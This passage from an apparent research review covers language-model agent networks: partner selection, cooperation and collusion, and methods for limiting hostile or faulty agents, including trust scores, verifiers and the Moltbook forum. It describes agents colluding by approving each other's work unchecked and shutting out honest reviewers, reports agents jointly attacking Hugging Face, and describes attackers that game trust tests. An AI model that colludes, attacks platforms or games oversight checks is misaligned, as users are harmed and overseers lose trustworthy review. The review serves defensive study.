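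The simulations also stopped much earlier than Holme and Newman's, which ran until no disagreements were left. In 2,000 steps, each of the 1,000 agents acted only twice on average, and with a p of 0.2, only about 400 links moved. A network might therefore become less clustered at first and still split later, although no one has tested this with these agents.

In another comparison, Gu and colleagues changed how the software selected the candidates, using the vaccine data from X.

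| Candidates offered to each agent | Final modularity |
|---|---|
| Agents with the most similar posts | 0.745 |
| Partners of current partners | 0.711 |
| Agents with the least similar posts | 0.694 |
| Random agents | 0.689 |
| The most distant agents in the network | 0.679 |

The clusters stayed most separate when the software suggested similar agents as partners. Whoever writes that software can therefore influence the network even if the agents make every choice themselves.

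Gu and colleagues also report that suggesting partners of current partners increased "stance polarization" the most. They define it as the difference between the shares of posts for and against vaccination. An evenly divided group would score 0 and a unanimous one 1, so the increase means that posts became more one-sided, not that the agents became more divided.

### What agreement among chosen partners can cost

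Agents can form separate camps even as their stated opinions move closer together. In *Agent-based Modeling*, Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 50 agents discussing gun control or abortion. Some agents ran on the language model Phi-4, while others computed a weighted average of their neighbors' opinions and their own original one. The researchers ran 540 simulations, varying the mix of agent types and the starting network.

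In every round, a fixed rule linked each agent to the five others whose stated opinions were closest to its original opinion. Phi-4, the language model, didn't choose the partners, so these results show what happens if agents listen to similar others, but not whether the model would choose similar partners itself.

Separate camps formed in every mixture. The starting network made no detectable difference, which is unsurprising because the rule discards all existing links after the first round. Camps were weaker among language-model agents, whose stated opinions had about half the variance of the numerical agents' opinions (0.30 versus 0.60).

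Jiang and colleagues then asked what the agents gave up to get closer. They assign each agent this cost:

Σⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)² + 5ρᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here zᵢ is the agent's stated opinion, sᵢ is its original opinion, and ρᵢ is how strongly it should hold on to the original. The sum covers its five partners. If an agent starts at −0.8 but it and all five partners now state −0.2, it has no disagreement with them. With a ρᵢ of 0.5, it still has a cost of 0.9 for leaving its original opinion.

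The price of anarchy is the group's total cost divided by the lowest possible total on the same network. It was 5.56 for groups of language-model agents and 1.14 for groups of numerical agents. About half of the difference came from the language-model agents moving away from their original opinions, even though every prompt included the text in which they had first stated those opinions.

The comparison favors the numerical agents because they choose their opinions to minimize the quantity being compared. Giving up an original opinion can also be an improvement if it was wrong. But if agents start with independent evidence, a group that quickly gives up its original views loses information, and the loss is hard to notice because its members agree.

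All 540 simulations met the researchers' definition of convergence, but the links became permanently fixed in only 18 percent of the simulations with language-model agents alone. In most of the others, the links continued to change at a steady rate, with agents keeping about 91 percent of their partners from one round to the next. Chazelle's result for two-way links doesn't rule this out, because an agent could be among another's five closest matches without the reverse being true. About 15 percent of the links were one-way.

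### When similar agents run on the same model

Choosing partners by similarity matters only if agents disagree to begin with. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) tested where such disagreement comes from. Despite the title, the links between agents stayed fixed and only their beliefs changed. In 2,560 simulations, 48 agents spent ten rounds judging medical statements, such as the claim that a drug treats asthma.

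Identical copies of one Llama model with the same role in their prompts all gave the same initial answer. Assigning them different roles, such as physician or mathematician, made individual agents change their beliefs more often but hardly affected overall agreement. When some agents ran on versions of Llama trained for particular fields, only about 70 percent of agents initially gave the most common answer. This share rose by 17 to 19 percentage points during the discussion, compared with 3 to 4 points for identical copies with different roles. The shape of the network had much less effect than the mix of models.

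If these agents could choose partners with similar views, they might therefore sort themselves by model. This is an inference from networks with fixed links. If it holds, agents would check their answers mostly with partners that tend to share their errors.

### Dropping partners that don't cooperate

Agents may also choose partners based on how those partners behave. In the game that Fardnia and colleagues gave to language models, a cooperating agent pays $0.05 for each neighbor, and each neighbor receives $0.10. A defecting agent pays nothing but still receives $0.10 from each neighbor that cooperates.

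Two cooperating neighbors therefore each earn $0.05 per round from their link, while a defector earns $0.10 from a neighbor that cooperates. If links are permanent, defecting always pays more. If cooperating pairs instead stay linked for 16 rounds, while cooperators drop a defector after one, each cooperator earns $0.80 from its link and the defector earns $0.10. The defector would need eight such partners to earn as much. If cooperators took ten rounds to drop it, the defector would earn $1.00 from a single link, and defecting would again pay more.

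In general, if cooperation costs c and gives each partner b, and links between cooperators last R rounds while cooperators drop defectors after L, a link is worth more to a cooperator if

(b − c)R > bL

This assumes that defectors can't easily replace the partners they lose.

In 2006, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts simulated agents that sometimes copied more successful neighbors and sometimes moved links away from defectors. Cooperation took over once the agents changed links fast enough relative to how fast they changed strategies. Agents with more links had to change them faster for this to happen.

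Rand, Arbesman and Christakis tested the idea with people in 2011. Cooperation declined when the links were fixed, when the software changed them at random, and when players could reconsider only 10 percent of the possible links per round. It remained stable when players could reconsider 30 percent. The random condition shows that changing the links did not sustain cooperation unless players could choose the changes.

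#### What language models did

Fardnia and colleagues used nearly the same game with groups of eight agents that could add and drop links. The table shows how often each model cooperated across three kinds of starting network.

| Model | All agents on this model | Four models mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 94–100% |
| Llama 3 | 86–100% | 87–97% |
| Gemma 3 | 19–76% | 44–81% |
| Phi-3 | 32–43% | 28–37% |

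In single-model groups, the cooperative models tended to add links, while Gemma 3 agents lost them. Partner choice would produce this pattern, but the experiment had no groups with fixed links for comparison. Mistral agents cooperated almost always and might have done so even without choosing their partners.

The prompt had a large effect on cooperation. Agents cooperated 65 percent of the time with neutral instructions, 93 percent when told to maximize society's wealth, and 89 percent when told to maximize their own. Agents told to maximize their own wealth may have cooperated more because they recognized that it helped them keep partners, but they may also have responded to the wording without working this out.

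Fardnia and colleagues conclude that random starting networks greatly improve cooperation. A simpler explanation is that cooperating cost less in those networks. Agents in the mixed groups started with an average of 2.5 neighbors in the random network, so cooperating initially cost about $0.13 per round. In the most clustered network, they started with an average of 6.25 neighbors, and cooperating initially cost about $0.31 per round. Each agent had only $1 at the start and had to defect if it couldn't pay. Agents in the clustered network also had few new partners to choose because they were already linked to nearly all seven possible partners.

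#### Changing partners without choosing them

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and changing links between language model agents, but did not let the agents choose their partners. It repeated an earlier experiment with people, using about 600 Llama 4 agents per network. In one version, the software fully reshuffled the network before each round. The table shows how often players cooperated.

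| Players and network | Fixed links | Reshuffled links |
|---|---|---|
| People, four links each | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| People, 2 to 16 links | 40.5% | 32.2% |
| Llama 4, four links each | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 4, 2 to 16 links | 31.4% | 36.1% |

Reshuffling reduced cooperation among people on both networks. Among Llama 4 agents, it reduced cooperation on the even network but increased it on the uneven one. These differences may be partly due to chance, since the results appear to come from one run per condition. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 from nine models because its average cooperation was closest to that of people, so other models might react differently.

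### When cooperation is collusion

In these games, cooperation helps everyone who plays. But cooperation between agents can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI agents jointly attacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The condition for cooperation to be worthwhile includes only the partners' gains and losses, not harm to anyone else.

Suppose agents review one another's work, and a reviewer does its partner a favor by approving work without checking it. As in the game, each favor gives the partner $0.10 and costs the reviewer $0.05, perhaps because someone may find out. If each favor also costs the users $0.30, two agents that exchange favors gain $0.10 together in each round while the users lose $0.60. The two agents still benefit from staying together and dropping partners that refuse, so they would treat an honest reviewer as a defector.

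Letting agents choose their partners makes it much easier for colluders to stay together. If software randomly pairs all the agents in a group of 20 each round, two colluders meet in one round out of 19 on average, or about five times in 100 rounds. If they can keep each other as partners after their first meeting, they spend about 82 of the 100 rounds together.

These figures follow from the assumptions, and no experiment appears to have tested whether language-model agents use partner choice in this way. The closest evidence comes from Cahyono's fixed pairs. After one member was replaced, many pairs soon resumed colluding if the reward continued. The remaining agent could not change partners. An agent with that choice could leave an honest newcomer and look for another colluder, so replacing one agent might achieve even less.

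Agents may also favor their own group without such a reward. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025) describes an audit in which many models reproduced the "us versus them" thinking seen in people. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites two papers by Messi Lee that report similar biases in language-model agents, including in-group trust that standard behavioral audits miss. Such favoritism could help colluding agents find one another and make them less willing to report a partner, though it is not itself collusion.

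Partner choice may also hinder collusion. Colluders have to recognize each other, which would be unusually easy in the public goods game because the software shows every agent what its neighbors did in the previous round. Honest agents could use the same information to drop colluders, much as healthy agents cut their links to agents in error.

Colluding agents can benefit from dropping their honest partners if any agent's approval is enough to release work. They can continue to approve one another's work, and they no longer have honest partners who might object. They gain much less if the work needs approval from a reviewer they didn't choose.

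## Can links be managed to keep teams accurate and shut out faulty agents?

Agents that choose their own partners could avoid honest reviewers, so a developer may prefer to let software control the links. The software can deliver messages to the agents that need them and limit the influence of agents that are wrong or hostile. Several research groups have measured how well this works in teams of language-model agents, including some teams whose links change during a task. Mathematicians have proved guarantees against hostile agents, even when links change, but only for agents that average numbers. Experiments on trust between language-model agents mostly keep the links fixed and change how much weight each message gets.

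### Sending messages where they are useful

DyTopo links agents that need something to agents that offer it, and no agent receives messages from more than three others. A manager agent sets a goal for each round and stops the team when the work is done. Lu and colleagues tested DyTopo with four language models on two sets of programming problems and two sets of mathematics problems. It was the most accurate method in all 16 combinations of model and problem set, and beat the best alternative by 6.1 percentage points on average.

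One alternative was a control in which the software opened about as many links each round but chose them at random. DyTopo beat this control by 10 points on average. The control also did worse than AgentScope, a framework with a fixed layout, in 12 of the 16 combinations. Changing the links therefore didn't help unless the software chose useful ones.

The methods had unequal message budgets. On HumanEval, a programming test, DyTopo used 9,453 tokens per problem (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 15,783 for the random links and 19,520 for AgentScope. But only DyTopo could stop early, and it ran for 2.6 rounds on average, while the other two always ran for five. When Lu and colleagues made DyTopo run for exactly five rounds, it scored the same 92 percent, so early stopping probably explains its lower token use but not its higher accuracy.

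Some of DyTopo's gain may come from how the designer tunes the similarity threshold above which a link opens. The main results use the best threshold. At that threshold, one model solved 49.8 percent of competition programming problems, compared with 48.4 percent using AgentScope, but it solved only 44.8 and 47.4 percent at the two nearest thresholds. On the harder mathematics test, DyTopo stayed ahead at the neighboring thresholds too. Lu and colleagues describe a version with permanent links but give no results for it, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same agents gain from links that change.

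*Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Guided Topology Diffusion, which designs a new layout for each task instead of each round, so the links stay the same until the task is finished. The method starts with a table of random numbers, one for each possible link, and turns it into a layout in 50 steps. At each step, it samples five candidate layouts and keeps the one with the best predicted balance of accuracy and cost. The predictions come from a small model trained on the results of standard layouts on 50 sample problems.

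Across six tests, these layouts reached an average accuracy of 85.7 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for the best earlier method and about 81 percent for a single agent. The methods again used different numbers of tokens, but this time the new method used clearly fewer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it used 4.8 million tokens, while the closest competitor used 15 percent more and was less accurate. When the researchers removed the predictor, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.1 to 88.4 percent, so a team with a poorly chosen layout did little better than a single agent, which scored 87.5 percent.

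The layouts also limited the harm from one faulty agent. When a randomly chosen agent gave wrong answers, accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 0.3 points, compared with more than 2 points for a fully connected team. But the researchers chose only among "non-critical" agents, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when many others depend on the faulty agent.

### Agents that turn faulty during a task

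TodyComm redraws the links each round in response to how agents behave. A small neural network scores each agent from 0 to 1 based on its past answers and those of its neighbors. The software then goes through pairs of agents in order of the product of their scores, linking each pair unless the link would exceed a limit or let messages travel in a circle within the round. Training adjusts the neural network so that the team's final answer is right more often.

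Fan and colleagues tested this with six GPT-4.1 nano agents over four rounds. In round 3 or 4, two to four of the agents suddenly turned hostile and argued for a wrong answer. The table shows the team's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Links | Two hostile agents | Three | Four | Tokens per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 46% | 42% | 610–620 |
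| Everyone with everyone | 65% | 47% | 41% | 741–768 |
| AgentPrune: weak links removed in training, then fixed | 69% | 55% | 53% | 361–417 |
| TodyComm: redrawn every round | 72% | 69% | 65% | 397–414 |

The comparison between TodyComm and AgentPrune is fairly good evidence that redrawing links helps when agents turn faulty midway, because the two methods used about the same number of tokens, although Fan and colleagues didn't set equal budgets. TodyComm's advantage was large when at least half the agents were hostile and small when only two were. But on medical exam questions with two hostile agents, TodyComm scored 61 percent, while AgentPrune and another method with fixed links scored 67 percent.

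A single reliable agent answered 71 percent of the MMLU questions correctly. The best-managed team with two hostile members did hardly better, and the team with four did worse. Redrawing the links mostly repaired damage done by hostile members, which an agent working alone would not have faced.

Allowing fewer links sometimes helped even more. When each agent could send to only one other agent and receive from only one, accuracy on MMLU with four hostile agents rose from 65 to 71 percent.

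### Ignoring the most extreme views

A neural network can misjudge which agents are hostile. For agents that average numbers, LeBlanc and colleagues proved in 2013 that a simple rule limits the damage even if nobody knows who is hostile. Suppose at most F agents are. In every round, each honest agent follows these steps:

1. Of the views above its own, discard the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
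2. Of the views below its own, discard the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Move to the average of its own view and those that are left.

For example, five agents score the severity of a software fault from 0 to 100, and each sees all the others' scores. Four honest agents start at 4, 5, 6 and 7, while the fifth is hostile and always reports 100. With F = 1, the agent at 4 discards the 100, has no lower score to discard, and moves to the average of 4, 5, 6 and 7, which is 5.5. The other three honest agents each discard 100 and 4 and move to 6. In the next round, the first agent moves to 5.875, and it continues to approach 6 while the other three stay there. With plain averaging, all four would reach 24.4 after one round and eventually approach 100.

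The hostile agent still has some influence. If it always reports 0 instead, the honest agents settle at 5. But it can never move them outside the range of their own starting views.

The honest agents need enough links to reach consensus. They have enough if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one agent in one of the groups hears at least 2F + 1 agents outside its own group. Up to F of those outside agents may be hostile, and the agent may discard F more as too extreme, which leaves at least one honest view from outside. The five agents in the example meet this condition for F = 1, because the smaller of any two separate groups has at most two members, and each member hears at least three agents outside the group.

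Without enough links, the rule can prevent agreement that plain averaging would have reached. Suppose two teams of four hold different views, and each agent hears its whole team but only one agent from the other team. With F = 1, every agent discards the one outside view, so the teams never agree, even if no agent is hostile.

In 2017, Saldaña and colleagues extended the guarantee to networks that never have enough links at one time. Each agent remembers the latest view received from each partner over the last T rounds and applies the rule to these views. The honest agents reach consensus if the links from every T consecutive rounds, taken together, meet the 2F + 1 condition.

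In the example, suppose each agent hears from only one of the other four agents per round, cycling through them in turn. Without memory, an honest agent would discard the only view it hears, so no honest agent would ever change its view. If agents remember the last four rounds, the union graph links every agent to every other, and the guarantee applies again. The agents send only a quarter as many messages per round, but some of the views they use are up to three rounds old.

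Both results are proofs about agents that exchange numbers and follow the rule exactly. Software could apply the rule to estimates that language-model agents report, such as costs or severity scores, but not to arguments in prose, which have no highest or lowest value. The rule also fails in a star network, where each outer agent hears only from the hub and would always have to discard the hub's value.

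*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that language-model agents can exceed a related classical limit, which says that agents are sure to reach agreement only if fewer than a third of them are faulty in arbitrary ways, including lying. In fixed networks of seven agents, the teams usually answered mathematics problems correctly even when six of the agents were "malicious".

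However, the "malicious" agents simply ran on weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, than the seventh agent did, and weren't hostile. In the fully connected team, 63 percent of all first answers were right, so the weaker agents must have been right more than half the time even if the strong one never made a mistake. With only ten questions per task, the experiment provides weak evidence about honest mistakes and almost none about deliberate attacks.

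### How one stubborn agent takes over

Most teams of language-model agents have no filter for extreme views, so a single agent that refuses to change its mind can have a large effect. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study this with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in groups. It adds an attachment to one's first opinion to the averaging rule:

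bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's belief in round t, and sᵢ is its belief before the discussion. The stubbornness γᵢ sets how strongly the agent returns to sᵢ. The resistance αᵢ is the weight it gives its current belief compared with its neighbors' beliefs, and wᵢⱼ is neighbor j's share of agent i's attention. If γᵢ is 0 for every agent, the model reduces to ordinary averaging.

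Abedini and colleagues ran teams of four to eight agents on fixed networks, using six models that included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents spent ten rounds discussing common-sense questions or which software tool suited a request. After each round, they reported a probability for every possible answer. One agent was an attacker, prompted to keep defending a random wrong answer.

The equation fitted these discussions well, explaining 85 to 98 percent of the variation in reported beliefs, depending on the model and the task. When the researchers fitted it only to rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, it still explained 77 to 97 percent. That prediction is easier than it sounds, because beliefs usually stopped changing within ten rounds.

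The good fit seems to conflict with the results of Probine and colleagues, who found that attachment to a starting opinion added little once their equation included a pull toward an opinion shared by all copies of a model. But the honest agents in each of Abedini and colleagues' teams ran on the same model and often started with the same answer. When they did, a pull toward an agent's own first answer was nearly the same as a pull toward the model's preferred answer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

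#### Why the attacker's position matters

Honest agents with no attachment to their first beliefs average the views they receive, so an attacker that never changes its view eventually convinces everyone it can reach, however little attention they give it. In the naming game, by contrast, a committed minority usually has to reach a critical mass before it can win over the rest.

Attachment to first beliefs limits the attacker. How much weight others' views have in an agent's final belief depends on

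ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, ψ is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If an agent hears only the attacker, its final belief is about 82 percent the attacker's belief and 18 percent its own first belief. If it also hears honest agents, they reduce the attacker's influence.

The table applies the equation to a team of six in which each honest agent has an α of 0.5 and pays equal attention to all its neighbors. The middle columns show the attacker's average share in the honest agents' final beliefs. The last column shows how often honest agents in Abedini and colleagues' experiments with teams of six switched from the right answer to a wrong one, on questions they all got right without an attacker.

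| Attacker's position | Share if γ = 0 | Share if γ = 0.1 | Share if γ = 0.3 | Honest agents misled in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 100% | 82% | 54% | 65% |
| Fully connected team | 100% | 47% | 19% | 33% |
| Outer agent of a star | 100% | 30% | 9% | 24% |

Shares of belief and changes of answer are different quantities, so only the rankings of the three layouts can be compared. The rankings agree, and the measured one also held across the different models. The star, a common layout for teams with a coordinator, is the most vulnerable of the three if the attacker is the coordinator.

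Adding honest agents weakens an attacker in a fully connected team or at the edge of a star network. It helps much less when the attacker is the hub of the star, because each outer agent still hears only from the hub. In the experiments, increasing the team from four agents to eight generally reduced the number of agents misled, but the reduction was smallest when the attacker was the hub. Rotating the hub should reduce the attacker's influence, as it does with a biased coordinator, though this is an inference from fixed networks.

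Abedini and colleagues also used prompts to make honest agents more stubborn and persuasive. This generally protected them but hardly helped the smallest model, Ministral 3 14B. Stubborn agents are harder to correct when they are wrong.

### Trust that depends on past answers

A designer can make agents pay less attention to unreliable agents without making them resist everyone. Abedini and colleagues tested this by attaching a trust score to each message. The prompt told the receiving agent to base its decision mainly on these scores and to follow the trusted agents instead of the majority. The scores were meant to change how much weight each link carried, without changing the links themselves.

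The software calculated trust from questions whose answers it already knew, using each agent's first answer, before the others could influence it. The researchers compared several versions:

- In the warm-up version, agents first answered ten test questions. Each agent's trust was the square of its accuracy, so 80 percent correct gave a trust of 0.64. The scores then stayed fixed.
- With random checks, every agent started with a trust of 0.5. The software updated the scores on a randomly chosen fifth of the questions.
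- The combined version set trust with a warm-up test and kept updating it through random checks.

The table shows the percentage of honest agents misled. In the last two rows, the attacker knew about the warm-up test and answered it correctly before starting to lie.

| Defense | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 22 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
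| Random checks | 35 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Warm-up test | 21 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Warm-up test, prepared attacker | 78 | 61 | 83 | 95 | 46 |
| Combined, prepared attacker | 36 | 8 | 35 | 15 | 17 |

Against an attacker that always lied, the warm-up test protected all five models and random checks protected four. MiniMax agents were misled more often with the random checks than without them, although Abedini and colleagues write that the checks helped every model.

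The warm-up test made agents easier to mislead when the attacker had prepared for it. GPT-OSS agents were misled 9 percent of the time without the test and 95 percent of the time with it. They probably followed the most trusted speaker instead of adding up the trust scores behind each answer. If the attacker had a trust score of 1 and four honest neighbors had 0.64 each, the honest neighbors would win a weighted vote by 2.56 to 1.

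Adding random checks brought these numbers down again, and Abedini and colleagues present the combination as an effective countermeasure. It was effective for Ministral and Qwen3, but with the other three models, honest agents were still misled more often than with no trust scores at all. Random checks alone might do better, since the attacker would have no fixed test to prepare for, but the researchers didn't test them against this attacker.

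An even more patient attacker could answer every ordinary question correctly and lie only about the one decision it cares about. Its score would stay excellent until the lie had worked. Abedini and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it.

### Checking claims as well as agents

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) combines trust scores with fact-checking and temporary isolation. A separate verifier checks each factual claim against outside evidence. Agents that make too many false claims lose influence, and the software temporarily isolates those whose rate of false claims passes a threshold. Unlike changes in trust, isolation removes links during the task, although the underlying layout stays fixed.

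The teams had six agents, two each on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. The full defense reduced the share of hallucinated (false or unsupported) claims from 0.118 to 0.072 and raised accuracy from 81.2 to 86.7 percent. Checking claims was the most useful single measure. On its own, it reduced the share to 0.089, compared with 0.097 for trust scores and 0.104 for isolation.

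Small differences between these numbers mean little, because the paper's tables disagree. For instance, the table comparing costs gives the full defense a hallucination rate of 0.081 instead of 0.072. Jamshidi also reports that the reproduction number fell from 1.08 to 0.81, but calculates it from modeled probabilities of adopting a claim.

Without the defense, agents made fewer false claims in a ring (0.091) than in a fully connected team (0.126) or a "scale-free" one (0.139). "Scale-free" is a misleading label for a team of six, where no agent can have more than five links. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have vastly more links than most agents, and the numbers of links follow a characteristic pattern over a wide range. The scale-free result is at most evidence about small teams with a hub, and it fits the other findings on hubs.

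Jamshidi also found that larger teams did worse. Without the defense, the hallucination rate rose from 0.094 with three agents to 0.157 with twelve. This seems to contradict Abedini and colleagues, whose larger teams resisted attack better. But their teams always had one attacker, so its share of the team shrank as the team grew. The share of false claims that attackers introduced may not have shrunk in Jamshidi's larger teams.

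### Trust needs an outside check

All these defenses need a way to tell which answers are right. Fan and colleagues used correct answers to train TodyComm, Abedini and colleagues used them to set trust scores, and Jamshidi used a verifier. When Jamshidi made the verifier misjudge 30 percent of claims, the hallucination rate with the full defense was 0.119, no better than with no defense, and accuracy was slightly lower. Corrupting the verifier also did more harm than corrupting one or two of the six agents.

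Experiments with people also suggest that feedback matters. Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) asked groups to estimate the correlation in scatter plots. Some participants saw clearer plots than others, and the researchers changed who saw the clearer ones partway through without telling anyone. In some groups, people could see how well others had done and change whom they followed. These groups adapted to the change, and their combined estimates were more accurate than those of their best member.

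This was possible because people moved their links toward those who had been accurate, and because accurate people were less easily swayed by others. Both effects gave good estimates more weight. But the feedback came from researchers who knew the true correlations. It also arrived after every round, so a person whose information had become worse soon lost followers.

Some teams of AI agents can get similar feedback, for example by running tests on code or checking a proof by computer. For a forecast or a policy recommendation, the right answer may not be known for months, if ever. Agents can see immediately whether they agree with each other, but agreement is a poor substitute for such feedback, especially once an error is widespread.

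### What isolation can remove

Even with a good verifier, stricter isolation doesn't always make a team more accurate. The software isolated any agent whose rate of false claims exceeded a threshold, and Jamshidi varied that threshold.

| Isolation threshold | Agents isolated, out of six | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.92 | 0.061 | 84.1% |
| 0.20 | 1.21 | 0.072 | 86.7% |
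| 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.089 | 85.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.104 | 83.9% |

With the strictest threshold, the team made the fewest false claims but gave fewer correct answers than with a threshold of 0.20. An agent that is often wrong may still have information the others lack, and isolating it removes that information along with its errors.

The number of links also limits how far a correction can spread. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, only one of seven agents had the right answer at first. The researchers trained a classifier on answers they had marked as right or wrong, and used it to estimate from each model's internal activity how reliable its answer was. Agents then adopted the answer of any neighbor with a higher estimate.

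| Fixed layout | Agents with the right answer at the end |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7 of 7 |
| Star with the right agent as hub | 7 of 7 |
| Chain | 3 of 7 |
| Star with a wrong agent as hub | 2 of 7 |

In each case, the correction reached all the agents linked directly to the one that was right, and no others. In the chain, which slows errors in other experiments, four agents did not learn the answer. The star with the correct agent as its hub used far fewer links than the fully connected team and did as well, but this layout is the most dangerous when the hub is an attacker.

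Changing links could ease this conflict, because the software could check a reliable agent's answer before giving that agent many links. TodyComm does something similar by linking agents with high scores, but it allows them fewer links if the designer sets a budget. No experiment described here separately measured how many errors and how many corrections such a system stops.

Rules that ignore extreme views have the same weakness, even though they use no verifier. In the severity example, four agents started with scores between 4 and 7 and discarded the fifth agent's score of 100. They would have discarded it even if the fifth agent had been an honest specialist who had found a critical flaw.

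## How do the links change among AI agents on an open platform?

Moltbook is a public forum, launched in late January 2026 and modeled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts while people watch. No designer decides which agents talk to each other, and the links between them change constantly. The forum's records cover far more agents than most experiments do. But the agents seem to influence one another much less than one would expect from the traffic.

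### Who posts, and who steers

Many of the agents use a program called OpenClaw. An owner sets up an agent by choosing the model, writing a file that describes the agent's personality and connecting the agent to Moltbook. According to *Form Without Function*, the agent then fetches an instruction file from Moltbook's server, every 30 minutes by default, and follows the instructions. The agent checks the feed and may comment or post. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* cites earlier work in which the personality file shaped behavior more than feedback from other agents did.

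There are far fewer independent agents than accounts. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, count 1.6 million registered agents, of which 174,458 were active between January and March. They flagged 66 percent of agents as possible puppet accounts because of unusual traffic, bursts of activity, duplicated content or synchronized posting. Any one of these signs was enough, which makes the test loose, since unrelated agents on the same timer may also post at the same time. Some accounts may not have been agents. *Let There Be Claws* notes that a security flaw reported in early February implied weak or absent checks on who operated an account.

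Whoever edits the instruction file can change the whole network. *Form Without Function* traces three sudden shifts to such edits:

- Between February 4 and 6, agents wrote up to 2.2 million comments in a day.
- On February 11 and 12, they created up to 148,897 posts a day but fewer than 10,000 comments.
- After March 1, the number of daily posts halved.

Agents obeyed new limits at once but ignored advice, such as a suggestion to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. The file is in effect a hub with a one-way link to every agent that follows it, but none of the comment networks described below includes it.

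### Few links, large hubs and little exchange

Researchers usually draw a link between two agents when one comments on the other's post or replies to its comment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that in the first 3.5 days, the median agent had replied to only one other. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) analyzed 161,320 links among 17,417 agents on February 2 and found that the top 10 percent of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. On February 4, the median agent had five links and the most connected agent had 16,879 (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*).

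Most links run in only one direction. The table adds figures from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 148,335 agents for a month.

| Source | Period | Agents | Links | Links returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 5,981 | 70,145 | 19.7% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | To February 4 | 22,021 | 209,504 | 12.9% |
| *Let There Be Claws* | To February 8 | 14,067 | About 109,000 | 1.0% |
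| Feng and colleagues | To February 28 | 148,335 | Not reported | 2.9% |
| *Form Without Function* | To March 9 | About 120,000 | 1,151,825 | 3.3% |

On human platforms, the share of links returned is typically 22 to 60 percent. The definitions in the table differ, so it doesn't show that Moltbook's agents became less responsive. *Let There Be Claws* counts only direct comments on posts, so an author's reply to a commenter in the same thread doesn't count as returning the link. The share also depends on the length of the record. In the same data, agents returned 1 percent of links over twelve days but only about 0.5 percent within a typical day, because a link returned the next day counts only in the longer record.

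These studies draw each link from the commenter to the author of the post. But a comment is mainly evidence that the commenter received the post, so any influence it shows runs from the author to the commenter. The author may never read the comment, and 91 percent of authors never commented in their own threads. An agent with thousands of outgoing links may therefore comment often and influence nobody. In *Let There Be Claws*, none of the 20 agents that ranked highest for commenting were among the 20 that ranked highest for attracting comments.

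Clustering, the tendency of an agent's partners to be linked to each other, also depends on the definition. Holtz reports 0.47 when every agent counts equally and 0.043 when every pair of partners counts equally. An agent with two partners has one such pair, while a hub with 1,000 partners has 499,500, so the second figure mostly describes the hubs. A hub's partners are linked to each other much less often than an ordinary agent's partners are.

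The communities depend even more on what counts as a link. When two agents are linked if they post in the same submolt, *Let There Be Claws* finds about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, or some 60 percent of all possible pairs. Most of these links exist only because so many agents post in the submolt "general". After the weakest 90 percent were removed, 35 percent of the remaining links connected different communities, and modularity was 0.65. In the comment network, 70 percent of links connected different communities, and modularity was 0.30.

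### Do communities last until the next day?

Most accounts are active only briefly. In the first twelve days, 46 percent of them posted or commented exactly once, and the median time between an account's first and last action was 2.5 minutes. Only 24 percent were active over a span of at least a day. These figures somewhat understate how long accounts stayed active, because the record ended soon after some agents arrived. But in the 40 days that *Form Without Function* covers, 93 percent of the agents with at least five actions took none in the last two days.

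The hubs also change. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, built a separate network for each day and found that each had a few dominant agents, but not the same ones from day to day. Lu, Meng and colleagues found that links were very unequally distributed in all eight weeks they studied. The two results are compatible because a network can always have hubs even if different agents fill that role over time.

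A research poster from spring 2026 reports that Moltbook's communities reshuffle almost completely overnight. The measure is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of agents that belong to both of two groups by the number that belong to at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is 1 for identical groups and 0 for groups with no members in common. The reported value is 0.0015, so two communities of 1,000 agents each would share about three agents.

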